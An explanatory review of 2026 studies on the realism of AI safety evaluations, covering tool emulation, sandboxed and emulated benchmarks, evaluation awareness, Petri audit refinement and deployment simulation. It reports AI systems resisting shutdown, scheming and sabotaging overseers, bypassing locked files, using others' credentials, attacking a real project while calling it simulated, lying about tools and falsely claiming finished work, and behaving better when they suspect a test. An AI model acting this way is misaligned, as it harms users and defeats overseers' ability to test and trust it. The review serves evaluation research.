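*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately newer models can stand in for tools. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the stored data as it stood before each call, the call and the tool's code. They had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data, without a reasoning step first. The study then compared their predictions with what the code did.

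The models predicted the data correctly at least 97% of the time when a call changed nothing, but all of them did much worse when the data changed. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Changes to the stored data | Correct reply | Correct data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

With three to six changes, at least 68% of the calls had the right reply but the wrong data. The agent would not notice the error until a later call. For example, it might pay a bill, receive a correct confirmation, then find the bill still marked as unpaid and pay it again. The tester would record a double payment that a working system would not have caused. The wrong data can also hide a real mistake, for example if the agent deletes an important file and the imitated system still lists it.

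The scoring was strict, because one wrong timestamp made the data count as wrong, even though the models lacked the information to predict some clock values. But an emulated safety test is harder in one respect, because the model usually has to work out the current data from the conversation so far, so its errors can build up. Even if it handled each change correctly 90% of the time, it would get ten changes in a row right only 35% of the time.

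### Comparing different benchmarks

Sandboxes with working tools avoid these errors, and 34 of the 40 benchmarks in the survey use such sandboxes. Li and colleagues argue that the field's reliance on less realistic environments may make agents look safer than they are, because more realistic benchmarks report more unsafe behaviour.

Li and colleagues' main example is OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging system in a container. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even when the user's request was harmless. They contrast this with ToolEmu's 23.9%. However, 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while 50% to 86% is a range of results. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, models and scoring, and any of these could explain the gap.

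High rates also occur in sandboxes. In one sandboxed benchmark in the survey, Grok 4 resisted being shut down in 97% of trials. In another, which tests whether agents scheme against their operators, removing one tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. That 56-point drop is about as large as the biggest difference between ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety.

In a closer comparison in the survey, Li and colleagues ran the same 12 models on two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. In InjecAgent, which is sandboxed, the attacks never succeeded against ten of the models. In AgentDojo, which runs in containers, they succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, and every model did worse than in InjecAgent.

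This fits the claim about realism, but the attacks and tasks still differ. It is also surprising that every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in AgentDojo, while none did in InjecAgent. A score recorded the wrong way round would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues point out that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's different workplaces, but that would also be true if the scores were reversed.

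Realism can also make an agent look safer. In WASP, the only benchmark in the survey that uses live websites, agents began to follow an attacker's instructions in up to 86% of cases but often lacked the skill to complete the attack. They might have succeeded on a simplified website. More capable agents will fail less often, so a low rate of completed attacks on a difficult website may not last.

### The same prompts with and without tools

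*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The bank forbids transfers above $1,000 and also forbids splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules in its prompts, with and without a tool for making transfers.

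Some requests called the transfer an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed an administrator's permission or described an emergency. The text-only columns below show how often the model gave advice that broke the rules, and the other columns show how often it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
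|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed permission | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, but only Llama was. A model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so the study compares the advice models give without tools to the actions they take with them. The study is still good evidence that a model's refusals in conversation don't predict what it will do with tools.

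But the study does not isolate the effect of realism, because the transfer tool changed what the agent could do, while the bank was equally artificial throughout. To test realism, researchers would give the agent the same tool in a crude simulation of a bank and in a realistic one.

The result also depends on whether a test counts attempted or completed harm. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when the bank blocked them, but completed them only 41% of the time when the bank allowed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed harm misses many attempts. But their two versions of the bank may have differed in some other way. In one example, the model planned to split a payment in one version and send it whole in the other, before the bank had responded to either plan.

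### More realism and less misbehaviour

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), which audited Google's Gemini models, points in the opposite direction from the survey. It adapted Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model plays the user and writes the tools' replies. Gemini agents were tested in 17 scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage their work or their overseers, and they misbehaved in 2% to 3% of episodes. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

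The abstract reports these two changes together, so the fall to near zero can't be credited to realism alone. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the researchers' post about the work, gives some separate evidence about nudges. The rate was 2% to 3% when the auditor only simulated the setting and watched, and rose to as much as 8% when it actively tried to provoke misbehaviour.

The post also describes experiments on one scenario, in which the agent summarises a budget that recommends replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing language that called the agent powerful and its environment a sandbox also reduced sabotage, but that language was again both a possible nudge and a sign that the situation was artificial.

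Realism could reduce misbehaviour because, according to the post, Gemini models sometimes played the role of a misaligned AI when they recognised a scenario as fictional. In a companion set of tests built on Google's real internal code, no Gemini model schemed unless the researchers added prompts that encouraged it. However, those tests used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of realism either.

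The way researchers choose scenarios can exaggerate such reductions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains that if researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, almost any later change will tend to lower the rate of misbehaviour. The Gram experiments on single prompts could have this problem, because they start from an episode that ended in misbehaviour and adjust a copy until the misbehaviour recurs reliably.

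To limit the problem in their own study, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their 11 environments using random combinations of 12 features and randomly chosen models. They then collected 628,653 episodes from 23 models and estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

P(misbehaviour) = 1/(1 + e^(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)).

Here b sets the base rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature on the log-odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

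One of the features was filler, which is content unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave. Real mailboxes and projects contain a lot of it, so adding it makes an environment more realistic in one respect. Adding filler increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. The environments were still artificial, but this is the best evidence here that the same change can bias results in opposite directions for different models.

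Lim and Neo (2026) came close to testing realism as a whole in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They ran the same three scenarios with the same instructions to the auditor, either from scratch or as continuations of real coding sessions. They measured the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than one from real use. It was 0.29 from scratch and 0.42 for the continuations, close to the 0.43 for the real sessions. But in the main text they report misbehaviour only for the continuations, so the comparison doesn't show whether realism made the agents look safer.

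They did find that one detail of the environment can reverse how safe a model looks. When an agent needed to edit a locked file, the three models bypassed the lock in 87% to 94% of audits. When the project had a written rule against editing locked files, two of the models never bypassed the lock and the third did in 13% of audits. An environment that leaves out a rule that real projects have would make those two models look far less safe than they are.

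A tester therefore has to measure the direction of the bias for each model by running the same scenarios in both environments with the same tools, instructions and judge. This takes many episodes when misbehaviour is rare. If the rates are 2% in one environment and 3% in the other, and the runs are independent, the tester needs about 1,950 episodes in each environment for the difference to reach two standard errors.

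### Evaluation awareness

Tests of language models have a source of bias that tests of a car's braking system don't. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently from how it would in real use.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s_test of test episodes and a share s_real of real ones. Let p₁ be its misbehaviour rate when it suspects a test and p₀ its rate when it doesn't. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, and nothing else differs between them, the bias is

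(s_test − s_real)(p₁ − p₀).

For example, suppose the model suspects a test in 40% of test episodes and 5% of real ones, and suspicion lowers its misbehaviour rate from 5% to 1%. The measured rate will be 3.4% in testing, but the real rate will be 4.8%. Running more episodes of the same kind will not reduce this bias of 1.4 percentage points.

Awareness of being tested also weakens the upper bound that a test without failures puts on the failure rate. If a model suspects a test in 98% of episodes and never misbehaves when it does, only the other 2% can reveal misbehavior. If real users never made the model suspicious, ten thousand clean episodes would then show only that its real failure rate is below about 1.5%, rather than below 0.03%.

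The direction of the bias depends on how the model reacts to recognising a test. In the Gram audits, Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised one, but sometimes it behaved worse, for instance because it concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it should pass. Some models may hardly react at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

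A tester can't measure how an agent reacts to suspecting a test just by comparing episodes where it suspects one with episodes where it doesn't. The scenarios that look most like tests are often the most tempting, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Suspicious environments and suspicious tasks

In a study of four models from 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguished two causes of a model's awareness that it is being tested (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). One is the environment, such as a tool reply that looks fake. The other is the task, such as a request to retrain the model's own successor. A more realistic environment can reduce awareness caused by the environment but not awareness caused by the task.

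Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They built their environment on Petri and copied the tools and system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To separate the two causes, they summarised tasks from logs of their own staff's work with Claude Code and had the models do the same tasks in the simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which transcript was more likely to come from a test.

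| Transcripts compared | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks in the new environment, and real sessions | Environment | Near chance for most models; the best was right 62% of the time |
| Sabotage scenarios in the original Petri, and in the new environment | Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri 74% of the time |
| Sabotage scenarios in the new environment, and real sessions | Environment and task | Models could tell them apart |

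The first row shows that the environment itself contained few clues that it was a test. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, and they often explained that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Most of the remaining test awareness therefore seems to come from the task.

Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of awareness need not invalidate a test. If an agent would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, s_test equals s_real and the bias disappears. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. The real sessions contained ordinary work, so nobody knows how suspicious the models would be if a company really asked them to retrain their successors. Where real examples of the task exist, replaying them can keep awareness close to its rate in production. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026),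 it stayed within 2.6 times that rate.

The pairwise comparison measures what a model can recognise when asked, which is easier than noticing a test unprompted. In a reply under their post, the Gram researchers call such results a possibly loose upper bound on awareness. The real sessions also came from one organisation and one model, Sonnet 4.5, so they are a narrow sample of real use.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These figures include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

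How often a model appears to notice it is being tested also depends on how testers count abandoned conversations. Petri's auditor can go back and try again when a model becomes suspicious, so counting only the final attempt makes awareness look rarer. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the final attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts.

A model may also register signs of a test without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of six open models, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers may partly have detected differences in subject matter, so this doesn't prove that the models had recognised a test. Even so, the result means that a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that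 it didn't recognise one.

None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. A language model judge flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. This is some evidence of safety, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would have produced the same result.

### Suspecting a simulation and suspecting a safety test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later work from AISI, distinguishes two beliefs that can bias a test in opposite directions. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are simulated, so the test overstates the danger. If it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger.

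They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted attempts to attack people outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra made such attempts in 32% of episodes and correctly stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so at least about 65% of its episodes with an attempt also included that statement. Claude Mythos 5 made attempts in 60% of episodes but made such statements in fewer than 10%, so at least five sixths of its episodes with an attempt did not include one. In a majority of episodes, however, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

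Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of episodes. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and almost never attacked. They may be better aligned, or they may only be better at recognising the test. Running the same challenges more times can't show which explanation is right.

Testers also can't dismiss an attack just because the model described its target as simulated. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, while describing the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes its situation as a simulation.

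## Is extra compute better spent on realism or on more attempts?

A tester can spend extra compute on making a simulation harder to recognise as a test, or on making more attempts to provoke misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) compares the two using Petri audits, which Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

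The auditor model in a Petri audit starts from a short instruction about what to test, such as whether an agent will tamper with a script that is due to shut it down. It writes the tested model's system prompt, the user's messages and the tools' replies. A third model, the judge, scores the finished transcript. The auditor can also go back and try another approach, which creates a new branch of the conversation. Ahlqvist and colleagues turned this option off for most of their experiments, so each audit was a single conversation of up to 30 auditor turns.

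### Critique refinement

Critique refinement, a method for adding realism, treats each auditor message as a draft. A copy of the tested model reads the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic-looking one for the next round. In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of revision. A knockout tournament then selects one of the four results, and only that message enters the audit.

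With N drafts and I rounds of revision, each turn requires N(1 + I) auditor messages, NI critiques, N(1 + I) − 1 comparisons and one reply from the tested model. Four drafts and two rounds therefore require 12 + 8 + 11 + 1 = 32 model calls per turn, compared with two in an ordinary audit.

To check whether the audits became more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the realism win rate from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). This is the share of pairs in which a judge model ranks the audit as more realistic than a transcript from real use, so a judge guessing at random would give 50%. The judge was a copy of the tested model, and the real transcripts were 20 Claude Code sessions and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

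The win rates below come from up to 149 audit instructions, and the costs from 50 of them.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Cost, ordinary audit | Cost, refined audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

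Realism improved for every model, but even the refined audits lost about three quarters or more of their comparisons. A refined audit also costs 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary one, not counting the realism judging. In the critique refinement experiments, judging cost $59,000, compared with $91,000 for producing the audits.

### Depth, breadth and drift from the test

Revising a draft more times improved realism much more than generating more drafts. On Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of revision on a single draft raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain that a critique identifies specific giveaways for the auditor to remove. Extra drafts only give the auditor more chances to avoid them by luck.

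But revision can also make an audit more realistic by removing what it was meant to test, such as the crime in a request for help with a crime. Judge models scored how faithfully each audit followed its instruction, from 0 to 1. With 16 rounds of revision, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while extra drafts alone left it unchanged. Combining drafts and rounds raised realism more slowly but preserved more of the test.

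The loss was largest for GPT-5.5, whose adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 under the main version of the method. To find out why, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on ten instructions prone to this problem. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific goal of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. A tester could therefore use a different model as the critic, although it may judge realism differently from the tested model.

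Drift doesn't account for the gain in realism, because win rates still rose on the instructions where refinement reduced adherence by at most half a point on the judges' original ten-point scale.

### What refinement changed in the models' behaviour

Petri's judge also rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour was. This misbehaviour score, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The refined audits changed in similar ways for all the models, with harmful requests becoming less blunt, building up more slowly and coming with less pressure.

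One instruction made the model a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the standing instructions stated this openly and the user asked for MDMA, which Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined audit, the instructions read like those of a normal online shop, and the user asked for sellers with solid reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers, returned a ranked list, and objected only a turn later. More repeats of the ordinary audit would probably have produced more refusals.

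GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits lacked the situations that had raised it. In an ordinary audit set at a power station, GPT-5.5 found falsified emissions reports and alerted the regulator against a manager's orders. The refined version had no such order and no breach of the emissions limits, and GPT-5.5 used the approved channel. The lower score is not good evidence that GPT-5.5 behaves better when a test looks real.

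Some of the increase for Opus 4.8 may come from longer audits instead of greater realism. The share of its audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%, and much of its new misbehaviour was false reporting during long tasks. In one case, the model told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool. A longer ordinary audit might have revealed the same fault. But length alone doesn't raise the score, since GPT-5.5's refined audits reached the limit most often and its score fell.

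### The comparison at a similar cost

To test the alternative, Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed branches again and gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30. They ran these audits on three models with 50 instructions and scored every branch separately.

The long audits had 235 turns, a length chosen to match the cost of a refined audit, but they actually cost 0.59 to 0.81 times as much. A fault in the refinement code had raised the cost of refined audits, which missed most of the discount that providers give for text a model has recently processed. With an estimated correction for this fault, the long audits cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as refined audits.

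| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median branches per long audit | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Win rate, ordinary audit | 9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Win rate, most realistic branch | 18% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Win rate, refined audit | 28% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Cost of long audit relative to refined, as spent | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Cost of long audit relative to refined, corrected | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

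Refinement was clearly better for realism. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the most realistic branch was about as easy to recognise as an ordinary audit. The selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognise.

For misbehaviour, the result was the opposite, with the highest-scoring branch scoring above the refined audit on all three models. But picking the worst of several branches raises the score even if the extra turns have no effect on behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 5% of branches, and the branches are independent, the worst of eight will show misbehaviour 34% of the time. The chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one branch also grows with the number of branches.

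Ahlqvist and colleagues dealt with this problem for realism by selecting the most realistic branch using half of the real transcripts and scoring it against the other half. Without this precaution, the figure for Sonnet 4.6 would have been 26% instead of 18%. For misbehaviour, however, they report the same score they used to select the branch.

Selecting the worst branch is harmless if the goal is to find failures, because the tester can read that branch to check that the misbehaviour is real. But the resulting score can't be used as an average, and comparing it with the score from a single refined audit is unfair, because the worst of several refined audits would also score higher than a single one.

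Later branches also followed the test instruction less closely, with adherence scores averaging 0.85 to 0.88 in the first branch but only about 0.43 to 0.52 from the fourth branch on. Among branches that followed the instruction nearly as well as the first, the worst for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.35 for the refined audit. One refined attempt therefore found about as much misbehaviour as the worst of several comparably adherent ordinary attempts. For GPT-5.5, extra branches were plainly the better choice, since refinement lowered its misbehaviour score.

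The study leaves out what may be the strongest alternative, running many separate ordinary audits. For the cost of one refined audit of Sonnet 4.6, a tester could run about 21 ordinary ones, each with a fresh start and, if enough instructions are available, a new scenario. The study's counts suggest that this would find more failures per dollar. With refinement, Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful or misguided request in 19 audits instead of 4, nearly five times as many for 21 times the cost. For Opus 4.8, clear cases of misreporting and similar faults in long tasks rose from 5 to 14, for 23 times the cost.

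These ratios hold only if further ordinary audits keep finding new cases at the same rate. They also don't account for differences between the failures. A model that refuses every blunt request may still go along with a disguised one, and a tester who runs only ordinary audits could miss that, no matter how many they run. It would make sense to start with ordinary audits and then refine the scenarios in which the model refused or seemed to recognise a test.

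Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend extra turns for provoking as much misbehaviour as possible from current models. In their view, these models rarely seem to behave well just because they suspect a test. If a tester worries that a model does this, they recommend refinement instead. That is reasonable, but a tester can't easily tell whether a model is doing it.

### Running the model in its real harness

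Refinement uses extra compute for realism at every turn, while Ahlqvist and colleagues' other technique does much of that work once. DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) runs the tested model inside a real coding harness, the program that gives a model its standing instructions and tools and connects it to a computer. It supports Claude Code and the equivalent products from OpenAI and Google. The auditor still plays the user and controls what the tools appear to return, but it no longer has to invent the instructions or the tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the software's documentation, a tester can also load a real code repository so that the agent sees real content when it opens a file.

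A harness audit doesn't need the 30 extra model calls per turn, although the harness's long instructions give the model more text to process. The building work is already done for the three supported products, but a company with its own agent would have to connect it first. If that took $5,000 of engineering time, it would equal the extra cost of about 270 refined audits of Sonnet 4.6.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested DISH on 12 coding instructions and a rephrased version of each.

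| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, harness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Adding four rounds of refinement to the harness gave every model its highest win rate, which was 9% for GPT-5.5. Refinement also made models mention a test less often, which the harness alone did not.

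These scenarios include chances to escape the developer's control or sabotage a competitor, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test. To test the environment separately from the task, as Souly and colleagues had done, the researchers also started audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Because both had the same task, a perfect simulation would have been chosen half the time. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still chose the simulation less than 20% of the time with the better of the two techniques, so much of the gap comes from the simulation itself. Combining the techniques did not reliably help.

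Other one-off work can also improve realism. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code. In five scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on software tests, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the same library. Rewriting that scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. An hour of work on the scenario may therefore improve realism more than a large amount of compute used on its surroundings.

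Realistic user messages seem to help less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that made single messages harder to tell from real ones but did not make whole audits more convincing. Harmful scenarios and unnatural conversations still made the audits recognizable as tests. Starting from real sessions avoids some of this. In Lim and Neo's continuation audits, differences between starting sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in realism, and differences between tested models or scenarios accounted for less than 1%.

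### What a realism win rate can show

In critique refinement, copies of the tested model write the critiques, choose the winning drafts and judge the result. The method could therefore be optimizing for that model's biases rather than for realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The win rates changed, but refinement and the harness each still improved realism, and combining them still worked best. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from a quirk of one model, but they could still reflect a bias that both models share.

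The arrangement also gives the tested model some control over its own test. To keep tests recognisable, it could recommend changes that leave an identifiable sign, or falsely report that an audit was convincing. The researchers saw no indication of this, but they did not study it closely.

The win rate also depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. An audit about a harmful request could therefore score below 50% even if the simulation were perfect. The real sessions that Lim and Neo started from also won less than half of their comparisons. A tester should use the measured score of real transcripts on similar subjects as the target.

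Win rates also don't always produce a consistent ranking, so an audit method that beats another is not necessarily closer to real use. In repeated experiments with Opus 4.7 on the re-created coding tasks, the judge preferred harness audits to ordinary ones 59% of the time. Yet harness audits won only 13.6% of their comparisons with real sessions, while ordinary audits won 15.8%. That small difference may be noise, but the same contradiction appeared within individual tasks, in 13 of 250 cases.

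Even a reliable realism win rate would not show whether more realism changes a model's behaviour, and no known formula converts it into the bias in a measured failure rate. When Kissane and colleagues used their library to make audits more realistic, they found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. With 50 audits per condition, they could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

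### Why the scores are not failure rates

Testers can't use refined audits or extra branches to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. As in other searches for failures, the scenarios are not a random sample of real use. Refinement then changes those scenarios, and testers keep only the worst branch. Also, the misbehaviour score measures severity, so an average of 0.35 doesn't mean that the model misbehaved in 35% of audits.

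Realistic audits could at best estimate how often a model misbehaves once a certain situation arises. If that rate were 20% and the situation arose in one of every 100,000 real sessions, the situation would cause one failure per 500,000 sessions. The audits don't measure how often the situation arises, and any error in estimating that frequency produces a proportional error in the estimated failure rate.

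Even the 20% would be hard to measure, because a realistic auditor doesn't always create the opportunity it is supposed to test. Lim and Neo tested whether coding agents would use a colleague's login details when their own stopped working. The agents did so in 1% to 6% of audits. In some of the others, they never ran a command that would have revealed the details, so those audits are not evidence that the agents wouldn't have used them. Results can also be unusable when an agent recognises the simulation. In their investigation of Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results.

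## Do realistic tests predict what happens after release?

A developer with a model already in use has a record of what people ask for and how often, which invented scenarios can't provide. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to replay that record with a new model before its release. The replayed conversations are a random sample of real use, so the share of bad responses is an estimate of the new model's failure rate after release. A few weeks after release, the developer can measure the real rate and compare it with the estimate.

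The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the responses with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
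4. Fix the instructions for a grader model and use it to measure how often each tracked behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one response, in a conversation the old model helped shape. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

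Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out ChatGPT's Enterprise customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of real use. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were kinds of misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

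The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. They first looked at the real results on 21 April, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, although the model was already in use.

### Directions and rates

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues made this forecast by comparing the new model's rate in simulation with the old model's. They then compared the method's accuracy with that of a test OpenAI already used, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult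 prompts correctly predicted seven (54%).

Five cases account for that gap, and three of them concern extremist content. No model failed the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both close to guessing.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A correlation that high is easier to achieve than it may seem, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulated rates and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's real rates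 reused as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5-fold with either method.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

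The forecast did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate about three times too low.

For the formal comparison, the researchers had registered a score in advance. If a behaviour occurs K times in N real responses and the forecast rate was p, the score is

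−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the real count less surprising. Simulation scored better than unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A transcription error had at first put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which flattered the simulation, and the researchers corrected it.

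This score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them determine the result. The average would have favoured simulation if fabricated facts had been left out of the behaviours scored. Twenty behaviours from one release are too few to show that either forecast is generally better. Compared with the difficult prompts, simulation scored better on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but this analysis includes a correction the researchers made after they knew the results, and they don't treat the finding as confirmation.

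They also report that the simulated rate was closer than the old rate to the real one for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison includes only cases in which assuming no change was bound to do badly, and a developer, who sees only the predicted changes, can't identify those cases beforehand. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold for eight behaviours, and the real rates moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

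### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4) for the real rate, and r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations taken from GPT-5.2. Then

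r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4→5.2)].

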